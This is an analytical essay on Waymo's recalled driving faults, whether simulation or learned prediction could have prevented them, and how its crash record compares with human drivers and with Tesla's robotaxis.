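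Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which knows far more than anyone else about what its software did but also has an interest in how the faults look. Most of the failures in the table involve how the car prioritized risks. A more accurate world model wouldn't necessarily help with that, because a car can predict the result of each action correctly and still choose the wrong one.

### Whether better simulation would have caught the faults

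Of these failures, simulation was most likely to catch the ones with school buses, because the scene is common, the correct behaviour is easy to score, and the fault arrived with a particular software release. Engineers could have run the old and new versions through the same few thousand simulated bus stops and counted how often each drove off too early. Perhaps Waymo's simulated tests didn't include enough of these scenes, or the simulated buses never led the car to predict that it was in the way. The second problem would be harder to notice, because the tests would seem to cover school buses.

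The hidden officer is also a good case to simulate. Engineers can take a scene with an officer directing traffic, send a simulated lorry between the officer and the car, and vary how long it blocks the view. Somebody has to think of that test, but software could routinely hide every important object in every test for a few seconds. This would also test whether the car loses track of cyclists and fallen scooter riders.

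For floods, the simulator would have to model what the water does to the car as well as how it looks. A test that counted only collisions would pass a car that drove slowly into deep water, or one that crossed the cones into a closed lane where no one was working. Engineers would need to count entering either area as a failure, even without a collision.

The closed lanes are the strongest evidence against the view that simulation would have been enough. By June, Waymo had at least 13 real examples and a simulator in which engineers could vary them, yet its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. Waymo hasn't said how it tested the June software, so it may not have used the simulator much. But the recurrence shows that knowing about a hazard and having a powerful simulator don't guarantee a fix.

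One possible reason is that the remaining failures were rare. Suppose the fleet passes 1,000 coned-off lanes a day and wrongly enters one in 5,000. It would enter a closed lane about every five days, roughly the rate in October. A test with 1,000 simulated closures would have an 82% chance of showing no failures. Engineers would need about 15,000 simulated closures without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 5,000. A simulator can run that many tests, but they are useful only if it reproduces whatever confuses the car. If headlights reflecting off wet cones confuse the car, for example, and the simulator draws those reflections wrongly, running more tests won't reveal the problem.

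### Whether the faults show a limit of learned prediction

The critics' case is strongest for the traffic break and the coned lanes. In both, the car may have predicted the next few seconds well and still missed why people had kept a space clear. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity, in which people wave each other through and improvise when the lights fail, and that the social part was always going to be hard for robotaxis. Missy Cummings and Gary Marcus would probably say that the cars recognised the objects without understanding the situation.

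But prediction could in principle have produced the right behavior. Human drivers rarely overtake a patrol car that is weaving across the freeway, or steer between cones into a closed lane, so a policy trained to copy them would learn to avoid both, given enough recordings of these situations. Either the training data contained too few, or something else in the software outweighed what the policy had learned. Waymo's explanation for what happened in May, that its cars put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, suggests that the software was at least partly the cause.

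The school-bus recall is the only one that Waymo blames on a forecast of other road users' behaviour. Waymo didn't say whether the new prediction method was a learned model, but it probably was, since the company uses its large neural network to predict what others will do. The forecast did harm only because of a separate feature for clearing the way. Developers who dislike hybrids of rules and learning, such as Wayve's Alex Kendall, could cite this as an example of two reasonable parts combining badly, but only if the feature was a hand-written rule, and Waymo hasn't said whether it was.

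These faults also count against the view that independent checks make prediction safe enough, because Waymo's cars have such checks and still passed school buses and entered closed lanes. The checks may have prevented collisions, which is more important than preventing violations. In the school-bus filing, Waymo stressed that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working fully while its cars drove past. But the law requires drivers to stop because a child may run out from behind the bus, and a check that prevents collisions with people it can detect offers less protection in that case.

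All four hazards are fairly ordinary. Drivers routinely meet roadworks and school buses, and police regularly direct traffic by hand. The faults therefore don't directly support Koopman's heavy-tail argument, but they are better evidence for his doubts about patching. In his arithmetic, he assumes that each fix completely removes one hazard, but Waymo's fixes for closed lanes and school buses don't seem to have done so.

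It is unclear how much the software improved. Waymo listed 13 closed-lane entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, when the number of recalled cars was about 16% higher. That is roughly 30% fewer per car per day, but the comparison is very rough. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and referred to "other events" that it didn't list, and the number of cars is a poor guide to how often they passed a closure. Measuring the improvement would require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after each update.

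Keeping the cars off freeways stopped them from entering closed freeway lanes, which the software fixes could not do. Such operating limits are a sensible fallback for a Level 4 service, but they reduce what it can offer. Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio while it reviewed its flood procedures, and without freeways it can no longer use the fastest route across many cities.

Operating limits could also help with school buses. Austin's school district, for example, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Limits would help much less with hand signals, because police may start directing traffic at any junction after a crash or a power cut, often without notice, and a car already waiting there has to follow the officer's signals.

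## What the overall crash record shows about the dispute

During the months when Waymo's cars were driving into floods and closed lanes, they were also in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In September 2026 Waymo announced crash figures for the 271.3 million driverless miles its cars had covered in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of June. The cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have been in about 1,023, so Waymo's total was 82% lower. Its cars were in 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected for human drivers.

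Three serious crashes is a small number, but the difference is too large to be luck. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes.

The reduction varies a lot between types of crash, as the injury figures from Waymo's data page show.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
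|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, found the same 96% reduction at junctions, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Junctions are where a car most needs to predict what others will do, so this result counts against the expectation that bad forecasts cause frequent injuries.

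Nearly half of Waymo's remaining crashes are rear-end crashes, and in most of these another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### Matching the roads and the reports

A fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads. Waymo builds its human benchmark from mileage data and police-reported crashes for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Because crash rates differ so much between places, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust it for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

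It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The familiar figure of one crash every 535,000 miles counts crashes, while a given vehicle is in a crash about every 300,000 miles.

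The least certain step is the adjustment for unreported human crashes. Companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA, but many human drivers never call the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark accordingly. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, employs Teoh and colleagues and did its own matching. Its researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same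 reduction as in Waymo's figures. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

### Empty cars, remote helpers and freeways

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which has no occupants to injure. Among the more severe crashes up to 2024, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

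Going by Jang's figures, Waymo would have had roughly 284 injury crashes instead of 182 if all its cars had been occupied and injuries had been as common as in Jang's occupied group. The reduction would then be 72%, or 59% without the correction for unreported crashes, so neither objection comes close to explaining the whole difference.

Another complaint is that Waymo's cars are newer than the average driver's. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared 25 million Waymo miles with human drivers in recent models. Bodily injury claims were still 90% lower. Critics could also ask for a comparison with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted one with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but only about a million driverless Waymo miles were available at the time.

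The comparison can't test Missy Cummings's doubt that Waymo would succeed on highways, because the benchmark includes only surface streets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use during the IIHS study, account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo says it will publish separate figures for freeways once its cars have driven enough miles there, which will take longer now that it has withdrawn from freeways.

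Cummings also pointed to the cars' dependence on remote staff, after the San Francisco power cut left cars waiting for help. Waymo replies that remote staff only give the car extra information in unusual situations, and that an independent audit found the arrangement in line with good industry practice. That answers the charge that people are secretly driving the cars, but it doesn't show how many crashes the help prevented. The crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of the cars and remote staff. On city streets, that performance easily meets Cummings's standard of slightly beating the average driver.

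### How many miles a death rate requires

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the evidence about them is weaker. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was safer than human drivers.

Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, the fleet has to drive far enough that a rate of F would have produced a spotless record only 5% of the time:

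(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes the required distance, n, about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 at between about 1.1 and 1.4, which gives required distances of 272 million and 214 million miles, respectively. The longer distance is more appropriate because the rate has been falling since 2022. Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June, just short of the 272 million required.

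But the rule applies only if nobody has died. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison, but at least two have involved its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another driver then struck the motorcyclist. Neither crash sounds like the Waymo's fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that someone else caused.

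Each death raises the distance considerably. The table uses the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events.

| Fatal crashes so far | Highest rate consistent with 271.3 million miles (95% confidence) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 705 million |

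Based on two fatal crashes, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is 0.7 per 100 million miles, but the true rate could be twice the national one. Its cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, their total would reach 572 million around the end of 2027, which would be enough to show a rate below the national one only if there had been no further deaths.

The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark. It includes motorcycles and fast rural roads, which makes it too lenient for a car on city streets. But it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, and one death often involves two vehicles, which makes it too strict for a count of the crashes one fleet was in.

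Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%. A measurement that precise requires about 96 deaths, which would take that many miles at the human rate. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone. A later post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that developers don't start from complete ignorance, because they take many precautions before a car goes on the road. Safe miles then add to the confidence they already had. The post concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove this way, because the final confidence depends heavily on how confident the developers were at the start.

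The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence about deaths, since many of the same crashes cause both. It could mislead if driverless cars had a rare kind of failure that tended to kill people outright. Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, though the results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

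### Rare hazards within a low average

If a particular fault causes one death every billion miles on average, there is a 76% chance that it would not yet have caused any in Waymo's 271 million miles. The record can therefore rule out a large total risk from all rare hazards, at least on the streets where the cars have driven, but it can't show that any particular hazard is harmless. If Philip Koopman is right about the heavy tail, most of the remaining danger could lie in hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

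But the total harm matters most to the public, and injury figures from city streets are evidence against the claim that such faults cause a lot of it.

An average over past miles is less informative about a sudden change. Waymo's record combines all its software versions, but a single update introduced its school-bus fault. Over the whole period, Waymo's cars were in about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have been. A bad update would cancel that reduction if it caused 55 serious crashes before engineers withdrew it.

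The figures also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. A car that passes a school bus while a child is crossing adds nothing to the injury rate unless it hits the child. Waymo's count of serious crashes was about three in December 2025 and still about three in June 2026, a period that included the San Antonio flood and the spring entries into closed lanes. (Part of this may be delay. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time.)

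### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, in a situation much like that of the ball and the parked van. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

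Waymo's model of a human driver assumes someone who is sober and already looking at the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver would be. The claim is also plausible. If the car and the modeled driver both brake at 7 m/s², braking about 0.3 seconds earlier accounts for the difference between 6 and 14 mph, and a computer can easily react that much faster than a person.

However, the comparison seems to start with both drivers doing 17 mph when the child appears, so it tests their reactions but not their judgement beforehand. A driver who had slowed to 12 mph because of the school and the parked cars would have had time to stop. This assumes the same braking and a response time longer than about a third of a second, and most people take longer than that. Waymo's car may therefore have reacted better than an attentive person and still have been going too fast.

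NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The NTSB is investigating separately. Their findings will matter more to the dispute than the modelled impact speed does, because the car had to slow down for a child it couldn't yet detect. Either a world model or a fixed rule about schools and parked cars could supply the forecast that a child might appear.

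### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras and a single end-to-end network, so they are the closest thing to a road test of the simpler design. By July 2026, Tesla had reported 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. This is weak evidence, because human drivers would have about a 41% chance of going that far without a crash that deployed an airbag on the Austin streets where Waymo drives.

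Under Kalra and Paddock's rule, Tesla would need to drive about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars injure people less often than Austin's human drivers, who have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. It would need nearly 6 million such miles to show that its cars do better than Waymo's there, which have 0.52 per million. These distances are not huge for a company of Tesla's size, so the comparison could become informative fairly soon.

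Most of Tesla's other driving has had a person on board. By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes from its Austin service to NHTSA, withholding the descriptions from the public versions of the reports. Most of the cars still carried a company monitor at that point. Monitors can correct the software's mistakes before they cause a crash, so the count doesn't show how often the software would crash on its own. Figures for the supervised system that Tesla sells to customers don't show this either. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites figures of about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for that system, compared with 230,000 for the average driver. It also points out that companies generally compare their systems with average driving, not with similar cars and drivers.

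Tesla also decides what counts as "notable", and outsiders can't match its total mileage to particular streets as the IIHS could with Waymo's. The IIHS says that Waymo is the only company to provide the driverless mileage it needs, and that nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates without such data. A good record for Tesla would be strong evidence that a car can drive safely without lidar, but a bad one would be harder to interpret because the cameras, the network or the lack of a separate check could be responsible.

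### What deserves the credit

Waymo's record supports the claim that a driverless car built around learned prediction can be much safer than human drivers on city streets. It doesn't show how much of that safety comes from the prediction, because the cars also have lidar and radar, detailed maps, a layer that checks each path, and remote staff. Waymo also chose where the cars drove and in what weather.

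Some of the benefit probably has little to do with forecasting other people. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have had about 54 single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, and Waymo's cars had none. A car can avoid most of these crashes by keeping to the speed limit and staying in its lane. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, none of which affects a computer. Even if no crash involved more than one of these factors, preventing all of those crashes would eliminate only about 54% of fatal crashes. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes suggests that its cars do more than avoid these three problems, although the two figures measure somewhat different things.

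Junction crashes are the best place to look for the effect of prediction, but caution could have the same effect. In crashes between vehicles on crossing paths, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human drivers in the same position. For crashes in which one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. The cars may have predicted the danger and stopped, or they may wait more often, or brake sooner once the other vehicle is plainly on a collision course, as Volvo's emergency system did in the simulations of the Tempe crash.

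Jang's sample doesn't distinguish between the designs either, since 79% of its driverless crashes were Waymo's. For now, supporters of learned world models can cite the record as evidence that the models work as part of a well-protected system, but it is much weaker evidence that a car could do without the other parts.
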